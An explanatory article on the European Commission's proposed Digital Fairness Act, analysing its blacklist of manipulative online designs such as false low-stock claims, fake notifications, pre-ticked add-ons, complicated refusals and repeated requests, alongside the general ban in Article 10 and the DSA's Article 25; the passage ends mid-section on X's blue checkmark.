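# The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist of banned online design practices

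## Manipulative web design and how EU law bans sales practices

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a proposed European Union law on how businesses may treat consumers, online and offline. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 11 November 2026. It would ban a short list of manipulative interface designs in all circumstances and replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the 2005 law with the EU's general rules on unfair selling. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must still agree on a text. The 2005 rules stay in force until a new law applies.

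Lawyers and designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is the fake countdown timer, which Euronews (2024) cited in a report on the Commission's review of consumer law. A shop's website might show a clock counting down to the end of a sale, then restart the clock when it reaches zero. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web, mentions pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups among the designs on the proposed list. For instance, an airline's payment page might add insurance through a pre-ticked box, or an app might ask for permission to send notifications again the day after the user declined.

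These designs work in different ways. The clock creates a false belief, and the repeated request wears the user down. The pre-ticked box relies on inertia, and it can work even if everything on the payment page is true. The difference matters in law because the UCPD has one test for deception and another for pressure, and a design that relies on inertia fits neither neatly.

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and started a website to collect examples. Software designers already used "pattern" to mean a standard, reusable solution, and Brignull applied the word to tricks that spread from project to project in the same way. He distinguished dark patterns from bad design on the grounds that their designers understand how people behave and use that knowledge against them. Under the UCPD, however, an authority can stop a practice without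 proving that the trader (any business dealing with consumers) meant to mislead anyone.

### The three levels of the 2005 directive

Every seller tries to influence buyers. A sign saying that a sale ends on Sunday hurries people even when it is true. The UCPD distinguishes this kind of ordinary persuasion from unfair practices at three levels, and an authority will normally try the most specific level first.

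Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a blacklist of commercial practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, with no need to prove an effect on consumers. The 2005 text had 31 entries, and the EU legislature has added more since. Many of the original entries describe old tricks that don't depend on the internet, such as falsely claiming that a shop is about to close down or telling people they have won a prize when there is none. A practice falls under the blacklist only if it matches every part of an entry.

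If no blacklist entry covers a practice, the authority applies the tests for misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it gives consumers false or deceptive information, or hides or omits information they need. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs consumers' freedom of choice. Relevant factors include the trader's persistence and onerous obstacles to ending a contract. Under both tests, the practice must also lead, or be likely to lead, the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions concern buying, paying, keeping or cancelling. The DFA would also count continuing to use a service, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe as a clarification of how lawyers already read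 the UCPD.

The general clause comes last and covers practices that the more specific rules miss. It bans a practice that falls short of professional diligence, roughly the skill and care expected of an honest trader in that line of business, if the practice also materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to. An authority relying on the clause must therefore prove both the lack of diligence and the actual or likely distortion. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a practice which meets the test for misleading consumers needs no separate proof of a lack of diligence.

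The blacklist reduces what an authority has to prove, as the example of a countdown clock shows. Point 7 of Annex I bans falsely stating that a product or an offer will be available only for a very limited time, in order to make consumers decide at once and deprive them of the time for an informed choice. Suppose a shop sells a coat for €60 under a clock showing ten minutes. An official takes a screenshot, waits for the clock to run out, and finds the coat still at €60 under a new clock. This proves that the statement was false, and the aim of hurrying the buyer is plain enough from the clock itself. The authority does not have to show how many people bought the coat because of the clock.

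Without point 7, the official would have to bring the same case under the test for misleading practices. The screenshots would still show that the statement was false, but the shop could reply that the average consumer sees such clocks everywhere and ignores them, or that €60 was a good price and people would have bought the coat anyway. To answer that, the official might want sales figures with and without the clock (which only the shop has), an experiment with volunteers, or a survey. Such evidence isn't strictly required, because a likely effect is enough and the preamble to the UCPD leaves the average consumer's reaction to the court's own judgment rather than to statistics. But neither side can predict the judge's view, and a large company can better afford to go to court than a small consumer authority can.

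The entries in Annex I are convenient but narrow. An accurate countdown clock falls outside point 7, even if it flusters the buyer. So does a page with a large green button to accept and a small grey one to refuse, since nothing on the page is false. Anyone who objects to it has to argue about its effect. The Commission tried to interpret the old entries more broadly in guidance issued in 2021, suggesting that nagging could amount to the persistent and unwanted solicitation that Annex I bans, although that entry refers to telephone, fax, email "or other remote media". The suggestion is reasonable, but the guidance does not bind any court.

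Cases outside the blacklist also depend heavily on how the law defines the average consumer. The preamble to the UCPD describes someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which fits a person buying a washing machine better than the same person using a phone at midnight. The consumer organisation BEUC wants the legislature to update the definition, and this is the first recommendation in its checklist, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Court of Justice already moved some way in that direction in *Compass Banca* (2024), when it accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. The ruling helps an authority explain why a green button influences consumers, but the authority must still persuade the court that it did so, or probably would, in the case at hand.

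### From a directive to a regulation

An EU directive sets a result that every member state must achieve through its own national law. An EU regulation applies as law in every member state without national legislation.

The UCPD is a directive, so 27 national versions of it exist. It is a maximum harmonisation measure, which means that member states may not, as a rule, be stricter than it is. The rules still differ between countries, partly because national courts and authorities interpret them differently. Some countries have also passed, or are considering, their own laws on subjects such as influencer marketing and digital subscriptions. A regulation would give every country the same text but would not by itself ensure the same interpretation, and Sibony and colleagues write only that it "may" reduce fragmentation.

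According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), harmonisation is the official rationale, but enforcement is the more important one. The Commission wants to pursue some infringements itself, and it can enforce only provisions that apply directly. It says so openly in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), where it describes the change of form as "a legal precondition" for centralising enforcement in specific cases.

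The DFA would keep the substance of the old law, including the general clause, the tests for misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist, as the European Commission explains in the same memorandum. The official with the screenshots of the coat could bring much the same case as today. The DFA would also add new entries to the blacklist and a set of specific rules for digital markets.

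### What the Fitness Check found

In May 2022 the Commission began a Fitness Check, its name for a joint evaluation of several related laws. It covered the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive from 2017 to 2023. The Commission published the results on 3 October 2024. The executive summary of its *Fitness Check of EU consumer law on digital fairness* (2024) describes the aims of the three directives as valid as ever, but the directives' effectiveness as "limited".

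Complaints and harm remained high, and the officials traced this partly to the breadth of the rules. Designers could not translate a general principle into a decision about a particular screen. Law-abiding traders could not be sure they had done enough, and they had little reason to do more while competitors did less. Few cases had reached national courts or the Court of Justice, so the principles stayed vague. Anyone who wanted to test them took considerable risks and faced "a difficult burden of proof". The officials also found that people are less likely online than offline to pay attention, read terms carefully or take in everything on the screen, which is hard to reconcile with the UCPD's assumption that consumers are circumspect.

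A longer blacklist follows fairly directly from this diagnosis, because designers and officials would both know in advance that a listed practice is banned. Two other findings weaken the case for it. First, the Commission counted the technological neutrality of the old rules as a strength. A general clause from 2005 can cover a design from 2026, while a list of specific designs becomes outdated as designs change. Second, public and private enforcement was insufficient across the board. A blacklist reduces what an authority has to prove, but an authority without the staff to bring even an easy case still will not bring it.

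Newer EU laws had not closed the gap either. The European Commission noted that they focus on certain types of trader or technology, so a consumer's protection can vary from one business to another. The Digital Services Act (DSA), for instance, bans deceptive interfaces only on online platforms, which do not include ordinary web shops selling their own goods.

The officials acknowledged that they found it hard to separate the effects of the three directives from other changes in digital markets between 2017 and 2023, and online effects from offline ones. The Fitness Check also may not have decided the matter. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already given the incoming consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, a mandate for new rules on dark patterns in her mission letter of 17 September 2024, two weeks before the results were published. The Commission has since described that request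 as following from the results, which it may well have known when the letter was sent.

### The estimates of harm and savings

Supporters of the DFA most readily quote a figure of €7.9 billion a year. In its Fitness Check, the European Commission gave this as a "conservative estimate" of what consumers lose through problems in the digital environment, with the heaviest losses among younger people. That is about €18 per person in a population of about 450 million. The estimate covers online problems in general, not just dark patterns, let alone just the designs on the proposed blacklist.

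The €7.9 billion estimate covers only the money consumers lose. The European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (July 2025), which set out plans for the DFA, states that the figure excludes lost time and non-financial harm, such as harm to mental health, and therefore probably understates the problem. For example, the estimate leaves out an afternoon spent trying to cancel a subscription and counts only the payment if the consumer is charged for another month. *European Commission publishes long-awaited Digital Fitness Check* (2024), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, can give the impression that lost time is included, because it reports the Commission's message that consumers lose "time and money" in the same sentence as the figure.

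Neither the Fitness Check's summary nor the call for evidence shows how the Commission calculated the €7.9 billion. An earlier Commission study on measuring consumer detriment describes one way to produce such a figure. Researchers survey consumers about the problems they have had and work out the average loss per problem. They record financial losses both before and after any redress, such as a refund, then scale the results up to the country and the whole EU. They also compare the survey with complaints data and with checks of sellers' websites. They count lost time separately and give it a monetary value. For example, if ten million people each lost two hours, and an hour counted as €10, lost time would add €200 million. Neither document links the €7.9 billion to this method, so the method shows only what a fuller count would involve.

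People do not report a pre-ticked box they never noticed, so surveys of this kind may miss the most effective dark patterns. Surveys can also overcount dark patterns when people blame a website for a purchase they simply regret.

Lewis Silkin also compared the €7.9 billion with the cost to businesses of complying with EU consumer law, which the Commission put at between €511 million and €737 million a year. The comparison does not show what new rules would cost or how much of the harm they would remove, because the lower figure is the cost of complying with the existing directives and the €7.9 billion is harm that occurs despite them.

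On the benefit side, the Commission expects its measures together to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The article describes new enforcement powers alongside the DFA, so the saving appears to come from the whole package rather than from the DFA or its blacklist alone. The article does not break down the figure or indicate whether the Commission assigned a monetary value to time.

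A saving of up to €13.7 billion can be consistent with a loss of at least €7.9 billion, even though consumers cannot save more than they lose. The loss figure counts only money, and the saving concerns future years. Growth in online shopping would explain some of the difference, and so would a wider definition of harm, perhaps one that includes time. How much each explains depends on assumptions that are not clear from the headline figures. Until someone reconciles those assumptions, it is a mistake to divide one figure by the other to show how much of the problem the DFA would solve.

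### From consultation to proposal

The Commission opened a public consultation on 17 July 2025, the date of the call for evidence, and closed it on 24 October, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing page by the European Parliament's research service, reports that consumer organisations asked for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for new ones. Sceptics also objected that the DFA could duplicate existing regulations instead of streamlining their enforcement, Goodwin reports. This objection has some force for online platforms, which the DSA already covers, but much less for the many traders outside it.

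In December 2025 the European Commission published a summary of the replies, *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), with a warning that they are not a representative sample of public opinion. People and companies chose whether to respond, and those with the most at stake had the most reason to. The Commission also surveyed children and held separate discussions with young people and stakeholders. Parliament had already called for legislation against addictive design (features that encourage prolonged or compulsive use or spending) in December 2023.

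On 9 November 2026 the news channel Euronews reported on a leaked draft under the headline *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Its examples included fake notifications and free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. The count of ten designs comes from this report, and Stanciuc repeated it, crediting Euronews, when the official text appeared two days later.

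The Commission adopted the proposal, COM(2026) 1100, on 11 November, together with two others. A simplification directive, COM(2026) 1110, would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive to reduce businesses' administrative burden. COM(2026) 1120 would replace the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, under which national consumer authorities work together on cross-border infringements, and would allow the Commission to investigate and fine traders itself in some of the largest cases.

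## The practices on the list

Part III of the DFA's Annex I would contain the new list. The DFA would keep the existing entries, which are divided into misleading and aggressive practices. With a separate part for deceptive design, new entries don't have to be classified as one or the other, which would be awkward for the pre-ticked box.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten practices on the published proposal's blacklist, the same number Euronews found in the leaked draft. She works for European Digital Rights, an association that has campaigned for stricter rules. Her examples are fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Stanciuc, relying on Euronews' reading of the draft, adds false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups.

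The nagging pop-ups and the repeated attempts are probably the same practice. If so, these accounts identify five entries, and otherwise six, so the list below is missing four or five. The descriptions are paraphrases, and what each entry covers would depend on the exact wording of the annex.

| Design | Accounts of the leaked draft | Accounts of the published proposal | What an authority would mainly have to establish |
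|---|---|---|---|
| False low-stock claims | Named | Named as a banned dark pattern | How many items the shop had |
| Fake notifications | Named | Named | Whether the announced event happened |
| Pre-ticked add-ons | Named | Not named | Whether the trader had selected the extra in advance |
| Complicated refusals | Not named | Named | How much harder refusing was than accepting, and perhaps why |
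| Repeated requests | Named as nagging pop-ups | Named | Whether the user had already decided, and how many further requests are too many |

### The leaked draft and the published proposal

The Commission could have replaced or reworded an entry without changing the total, so equal totals do not prove that the two lists are identical. The table does not prove a change either. Complicated refusals appear only in an account of the published text and pre-ticked add-ons only in an account of the draft, but both accounts gave examples, not full lists, and neither reports that the Commission added, dropped or reworded anything. Only two days passed between Euronews' report and the official proposal, which left little time for a rewrite, although the leaked copy may be older than the report.

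Free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions are the most doubtful case. They are most likely not on the blacklist, and probably never were. Stanciuc lists free trials under the subscription rules. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments on the published proposal, describe a rule that a free trial becomes a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirms this at the end. Free trials look like one of the ten because Euronews mentioned them right after fake notifications in the summary of its article, but that summary describes what the DFA as a whole would ban.

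According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(4)(c) would also make any breach of the DFA's specific digital rules automatically unfair. A trader that charged for an unconfirmed trial could not defend itself by arguing that customers would have subscribed anyway. It could still offer free trials if it followed the procedure, whereas a fake notification would be unlawful whatever procedure the trader followed.

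### False low-stock claims

A shopper looking at a coat sees "Only 5 left" under the price, although the shop has hundreds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, used a similar example when presenting the proposal, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's statement also gives the example of false claims that a product is almost sold out.

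The 2005 blacklist does not clearly cover such claims. Point 7 concerns offers said to last for a very limited time, whereas "only 5 left" states a quantity. Shoppers may infer that time is short, and the Commission's 2021 guidance placed limited-stock claims under point 7 along with fake timers, but a court might read the entry more literally. Point 18 bans materially inaccurate information about "the possibility of finding the product", but only if the trader intends to get people to buy on conditions worse than those normal in the market. A shop that sells the coat at an ordinary price can rely on that limit.

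The law is clearer outside the blacklist, where Article 6 of the UCPD bars traders from misleading consumers about a product's availability. With an explicit blacklist entry, the authority would not have to prove a likely effect on consumers' decisions or argue about whether "five coats left" amounts to a time limit.

Whether the claim is true is a question of fact, but an official can't always settle it from the screen. An official can test "only 5 left" by trying to order six coats. If the shop accepts the order and delivers all six the next day, the claim was probably false. If it refuses, the website may be enforcing a false limit, so the official needs the stock records. Article 12 of the UCPD already allows courts and authorities to demand evidence for a factual claim and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader provides none or too little.

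Stock also changes while people shop. Suppose a shop updates its website every two hours, and 40 returned coats arrive just after an update. Until the next update, the website will wrongly say "only 5 left", though the shop didn't make up the number. If the new entry, like point 7, applies only when the trader aims to hurry the consumer, the shop has a good defence. If it bans any false statement about stock, the shop must rely on the authority to use common sense or update its website more often.

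A shop could also make the counter accurate by holding 500 coats and releasing them to the website five at a time. The shopper would be just as hurried and mistaken about how scarce the coat is. An entry limited to false claims might not cover this, especially if the page said "5 left in this release". The authority would then have to argue that the overall impression was misleading, as it would today.

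### Fake notifications

The simplest example is a red badge with the number 1 on an app's icon when the app contains nothing new. The user opens the app to read a message that doesn't exist. A web shop could similarly show a pop-up saying that someone in Lyon has just bought the same coat, when a script has invented both the buyer and the purchase. The entry is less certain to cover the pop-up, because "notification" may mean only an alert that calls people back to a service, rather than any message about a supposed event.

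The UCPD's blacklist has long banned particular false messages. Point 31 bans giving consumers the false impression that they have won a prize, and point 21 bans marketing material containing an invoice for something the consumer never ordered. Point 22 bans traders from posing as consumers, which could apply to a dating site whose employees write to customers as if they were other members. Since September 2026 the list has also banned trying to make people replace consumables earlier than technically necessary, for example through a printer's warning about an ink cartridge that is still fairly full. No entry bans invented alerts in general.

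The empty badge is also a difficult case under the ordinary test. The information is false, but the authority must link it to a transactional decision, and the user has only opened a free app. The Court of Justice has interpreted "transactional decision" broadly, holding in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that it includes a decision to enter a shop, and opening an app looks similar. The DFA's explicit reference to continued use would help, and a blacklist entry would go further, because the authority would not have to identify any decision.

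Whether an alert is fake can still be disputed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the dating company Match in 2019 over emails telling non-paying users that someone had shown interest in them. Users had to subscribe to read the message. According to the FTC, many of the messages came from accounts that Match's systems had already flagged as probably fraudulent. The agency counted almost 500,000 subscriptions bought between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of such an email. A court dismissed this part of the case in 2022 because US law protects online services from liability for content that other people post.

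EU law does not give companies equally broad immunity for their own marketing, but the definition could cause a different problem. Match's emails announced messages that existed but left out that the admirer was probably a fraudster. Match could argue that such a notification is misleading by omission but not fake. If the annex uses a narrow word such as "fake", an authority would have to go back to the ordinary test in cases like this, where considerable money is at stake.

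The blacklist also overlaps with the DFA's rules on addictive design. Ströbele Romero includes misleading push notifications among the features that users could switch off. An invented alert would therefore be illegal, while an exaggerated one ("You're missing out on so much today!") might be lawful if the app let users switch such alerts off. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some addictive features might be unlawful even with an off switch, because the DFA's other bans could apply to them. She wants the legislature to clarify this so that companies cannot use the switch as a defence.

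### Pre-ticked add-ons

A passenger books a flight for €89 and reaches a payment page showing €103. A pre-ticked box further up has added travel insurance for €14. The passenger must notice the box and untick it to avoid paying for the insurance.

EU law has dealt with this design longer than any other on the list. A 2008 regulation on air services requires airlines and ticket sellers to offer optional extras as opt-ins. In *ebookers.com* (2012), the Court of Justice applied the rule to a travel website that automatically added another company's cancellation insurance to the price of a flight. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 extended the principle to most other consumer contracts. Under its Article 22, a trader needs express consent for any extra payment, and a consumer who paid because of a default option can claim the money back.

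The new entry would therefore change little for the passenger with the €14 insurance. It would mainly give consumer authorities another legal basis for acting against the design itself, even if nobody asks for a refund. It could also cover pre-ticked boxes that do not add an immediate payment. If a concert website pre-ticks a box for a free month of a magazine, for example, Article 22 may not apply because the customer pays nothing extra that day. Whether the magazine counts as an "add-on" under the DFA depends on the annex.

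Preselected extras are the easiest of the five designs to prove, because an official can open the page, touch nothing and take a screenshot. The remaining uncertainty is what counts as an extra. A delivery menu needs a default, so a shop that preselects its cheapest delivery has not added anything. But if it preselects express delivery for €9 when free delivery is available, it has arguably added €9, even though the customer needs some form of delivery. The test in Article 22, whether the consumer must reject a default to avoid an additional payment, would work here too.

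The law is less certain when no payment is involved, as a case against Facebook shows. Italy's competition authority fined the company €10 million in 2018. Half of the fine was for an allegedly aggressive practice, in which Facebook preselected a setting for exchanging data with other websites and apps and warned users about the drawbacks of turning it off. A court in Rome annulled that half in 2020 because the preselected setting alone did not transfer the data, and users still had to make a decision for each app. If preselected settings were blacklisted, regulators would no longer have to show that they are aggressive, but companies might still dispute what a particular setting does.

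### Complicated refusals

When a law bans one design, a company can often get much the same result with another. Some years after the 2008 rule on air fares, Ryanair required passengers to choose from a list of countries of residence in the travel insurance section of its booking page. To decline insurance, they had to choose "Don't insure me", which was listed between Denmark and Finland. Ryanair had not ticked anything in advance, so it could claim to respect the opt-in rule, but passengers who selected their country bought insurance.

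Domínguez de Olazábal's phrase "deliberately complicated refusal mechanisms" seems to describe this kind of design. Other versions could use several screens, a link in tiny print or a question phrased so that "yes" means no.

The UCPD's rule on onerous obstacles, in Article 9, protects only people who already have a contract and want to use their rights under it, so it does not cover someone declining an offer. An authority can still challenge the page as misleading or aggressive, but it must argue from general principles. This entry would therefore add protection for customers of ordinary web shops, which the DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces does not cover.

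The most developed practice comes from data protection. In December 2021 the French authority CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Facebook put the button for refusing in a second window and labelled it "Accept Cookies". CNIL reasoned that people who want to read a page quickly will accept if refusing takes longer, so their consent isn't freely given.

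CNIL's approach, which compares refusing with accepting, would make the new entry much easier to apply because an official could count the steps each takes. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes four, the trader has to explain the three extra clicks. A bare ban on "complicated" refusals would be harder to apply because it gives no point of comparison. Counting would not settle every case, though. Choosing "Don't insure me" took hardly more clicks than choosing Denmark, but the option was hard to find.

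Counting clicks also wouldn't help when the button to accept is large and green and the button to refuse is small and grey, since both are visible and each takes a single click. Refusing is made less attractive but hardly complicated, so this very common design may well fall outside the entry. One of the four or five other entries might cover it. Otherwise it would come under the DFA's general ban on manipulative interfaces.

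The word "deliberately" could change what an authority has to prove. If it is only Domínguez de Olazábal's description, the authority could focus on the design of the screen. If the annex contains a similar condition, the authority must also show that the trader made refusing difficult on purpose. Companies rarely write that down, but they do test designs. Suppose a shop tried a page with a plain "No thanks" button, saw the share of customers buying insurance fall from 30% to 8%, and went back to the old page. The test results would be strong evidence of purpose, but the authority would need access to them. Purpose would be harder to prove against a company that never ran a test.

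The entry would probably not make consumer authorities responsible for cookie banners. According to Busch and colleagues' collection, the DFA would explicitly give way to existing laws such as the DSA where they overlap. The rules on cookies and personal data appear to be another example. But it could be hard to tell which rules apply in practice, for instance when a single pop-up asks for permission to use personal data and to send advertising, and offers a discount in return.

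### Repeated requests

An app that asks to send notifications again the day after a refusal fits both descriptions of this entry. Stanciuc describes what the user sees, "nagging pop-ups", while Domínguez de Olazábal identifies the objectionable part, "repeated attempts" to make people reverse their decisions. Her version requires an earlier decision, so it would not cover an app that interrupts people with a different offer every day.

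Of the five designs, nagging depends most on judgment. Point 26 of the UCPD's blacklist already bans persistent and unwanted solicitations, and the Commission wants to apply it to nagging. In *StWL* (2021), the Court of Justice considered advertisements that appeared in the inboxes of a free email service and looked much like emails. A user had received three in about five weeks. The Court accepted that such advertisements could fall under point 26, which supports the Commission's view that the entry is not limited to calls and faxes. But they had to be frequent and regular enough to be persistent, and the Court gave no number, leaving the German court to decide whether these were.

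More recent laws describe the problem better but don't give a number either. Article 25 of the DSA lets the Commission issue guidelines on several practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with their experience. The Consumer Rights Directive has had a similar provision for financial services sold at a distance since June 2026, but member states need to address only one of three listed practices, which include repeated requests. The DFA would extend a ban to all traders.

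The Digital Markets Act already limits how often the largest platforms may ask for consent to combine personal data from different services or use it in certain other ways. After a refusal, a platform may ask again for the same purpose only once within a year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wait of at least six months before a user who refuses cookies can be asked again. Without a limit, an app that someone opens every day could make 365 requests a year, compared with one under the Digital Markets Act and about two under the six-month proposal.

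A fixed interval would turn much of the judgment into a question of fact, but it would not suit every request. For example, a user might refuse to share their location with a map app in January, then tap "Find the nearest pharmacy" in March. Asking again is useful then because the search needs the location, but the app has no such reason to ask every time it opens. A workable rule could set an interval and exempt requests prompted by the user's own action.

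A service can also repeat a request within a minute. Someone who clicks "Delete my account" may see a page asking "Are you sure?", then an offer of a discount, then a reminder of the photos they will lose. One confirmation protects people from mistakes, and few would call it pressure. The discount and the reminder are attempts to change a decision the user has made twice. Whether they are "repeated" attempts depends on whether one counts screens, arguments or visits.

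A trader could also try to keep users from ever making a decision. Many pop-ups offer "Yes" and "Not now" but not "No". On a literal reading, a user who has chosen "Not now" 50 times has never refused. An authority could answer that people can only choose from the options on the screen, and that 50 postponements amount to a refusal. This seems the better view, but a blacklist is meant to make such arguments unnecessary. Parliament and the Council could settle the point by requiring a clear way to refuse permanently.

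### Which entries would be new in EU law

Existing law already covers all five designs to some extent. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that it "often" prohibits deceptive design, but adds that this has not stopped such design from spreading. The DFA's definition of dark patterns is also only partly new. In July 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* noted that the EU had no official legal definition of dark patterns beyond online platforms. The DFA would supply one that resembles the DSA's wording. Ströbele Romero summarises it as interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate consumers.

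Which bans are new therefore depends on the trader. For a shop selling its own coats, the bans on complicated refusals and repeated requests would add the most, because the closest existing rules apply to platforms, financial services or personal data. Fake notifications would move from the general test for misleading practices to the blacklist, except for the special cases already on it. The ban on false stock claims would mostly settle how to read an existing entry. Pre-ticked add-ons would be new to the blacklist but have been unlawful in most consumer contracts since 2014, when the Consumer Rights Directive began to apply.

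The two entries that would add the most to existing law are also the hardest to apply, so the list would spare authorities less argument than promised. An authority can prove the use of a pre-ticked box with one screenshot, but it can already act against that practice. Existing law covers a fifth request for the same permission much less clearly, but even under the blacklist an authority would have to decide how many requests are too many before calling it unlawful. The blacklist would still help, because the argument would be about the meaning of words such as "repeated" and "complicated" rather than the effect on consumers, and a few court rulings could settle that meaning for everyone.

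## The general ban behind the list and the power to extend it

The blacklist would cover ten designs, but designers can devise others, so Article 10 of the DFA combines the list with a broader ban. Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Article 10(2) links this ban to the blacklist. Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add or modify entries by delegated act, which lets it change parts of a law using a power given to it by Parliament and the Council.

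Two provisions elsewhere in the DFA support Article 10. Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the digital chapter unfair in itself, and Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with that chapter.

### What an authority would have to prove

An authority relying on Article 10(1) would not need to find a customer whom the design had influenced, because a likely effect is enough. It also would not have to show a lack of professional diligence, which it must show under the general clause. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 5(4)(c) would also connect the digital rules to the remedies for unfair practices. Under the UCPD, these give customers compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract.

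The word "manipulate" is new to this part of consumer law, and the DSA uses it without defining it. The closest concept in the UCPD is undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. A pale grey button, for example, does not do this. If "manipulate" covers designs that rely on inertia or inattention, Article 10(1) would reach practices that don't fit well under the old tests for deception and pressure. The ban would add much less if courts treat the word as a synonym for undue influence.

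The word "otherwise" could also cause trouble, because it can be read in two ways. The UCPD defines material distortion as appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision, in a way that affects their transactional decisions. "Otherwise" may imply that deceiving and manipulating people are two kinds of distortion, in which case an authority would have to link every design to a transactional decision. On the other reading, a page would break the ban if it were likely to deceive or manipulate people, whatever they did next. That would make the ban much easier to enforce, and Parliament and the Council could secure this reading by deleting "otherwise".

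### A florist's checkout page

Suppose a florist sells a €45 bouquet online. The checkout page shows "Only 2 left". A large green button offers a deluxe version for €15 more, and a small grey link below it leads to payment. The page also states that the florist cut the flowers that morning in its own garden, and that customers who order within 42 minutes will get their bouquet tomorrow.

An official would first check the blacklist, which reportedly includes false low-stock claims. The florist ties bouquets to order and has enough flowers for 60, so "Only 2 left" is false. If the wording of the entry covers this claim, the official doesn't need to apply the general ban.

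The green button is a harder case. If no entry covers it, the official would turn to Article 10(1). The labels are accurate, so the authority would have to argue that the layout manipulates customers or distorts their decisions. Suppose the florist's own tests show that 10% of customers chose the deluxe version when both options looked alike, and 28% did when the deluxe option was green and the other was grey. In 1,000 orders that makes 180 extra upgrades, worth €2,700. This is good evidence that the layout changes what people buy, but not of why. The florist could say that the button drew attention to an offer people liked. The authority could answer that many customers never saw the grey link and thought they had to upgrade. Refund requests from people who hadn't meant to buy the deluxe version would support the authority.

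If an authority loses under Article 10(1) because it cannot show a likely effect, it will rarely win under the general clause, which also requires one. The older clauses are more useful for matters that may not count as interface design at all. For example, a florist might claim that its flowers come from its garden when they come from a wholesaler. A court might accept that the florist "operates" its page deceptively, but the authority doesn't have to win that argument, because the test for misleading practices already covers false claims about where a product comes from.

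The delivery notice would probably pass every test, as long as the van really leaves in 42 minutes. It hurries the customer, but the information is true and useful to them.

The UCPD gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(3) of the DFA would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A bereaved customer could well qualify, so the green button might be unfair on a page selling funeral wreaths, even if the same layout is ordinary salesmanship on Valentine's Day.

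Article 29 would matter later, when the florist reacts to the official's visit. Sibony and colleagues summarise it as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter. The Digital Markets Act has a similar rule for the largest platforms. If the florist replaced "Only 2 left" with "Selling fast!", which hurries people just as much but contains no number to check, the authority could call this circumvention. The florist would reply, with some justification, that it has done what the list requires. If similar practices also counted as breaches, traders could no longer rely on the list to know what is banned. Article 10(1) is a better basis for such cases. Article 29 would be more useful where the DFA requires a trader to provide something, such as a switch for turning off an addictive feature, and the trader hides it six menus deep.

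### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The wording of Article 10(1) comes largely from Article 25 of the DSA, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It protects all platform users, including businesses, whereas Article 10 would protect only consumers.

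Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, which covers many more companies than Article 25 of the DSA. Article 25 applies only to platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information for their users and make it public, such as social networks and marketplaces. The florist does neither, so Article 25 does not apply to its checkout page. Small platforms and search engines are also exempt. The exemption for search engines has become more noticeable since August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The designation subjects ChatGPT to strict duties under other parts of the DSA, but not to Article 25.

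Even on platforms, Article 25(2) makes a large exception for practices "covered by" the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. It could mean every commercial practice aimed at consumers, since the UCPD applies to all of them. Article 25 would then protect a small business buying advertising on a platform but not a teenager buying a game there, an odd result for a law meant to protect consumers. It could also mean only the practices the UCPD prohibits, which would leave the rest to Article 25. This second reading makes more sense, but the UCPD's general clause is so broad that it's hard to think of a manipulative design that would be lawful under it and unlawful under Article 25.

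### The blue checkmark on X

The Commission's first decision finding a breach of the DSA involved Article 25. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, a blue checkmark meant that the company had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. X then sold the same checkmark to any subscriber without a meaningful identity check.

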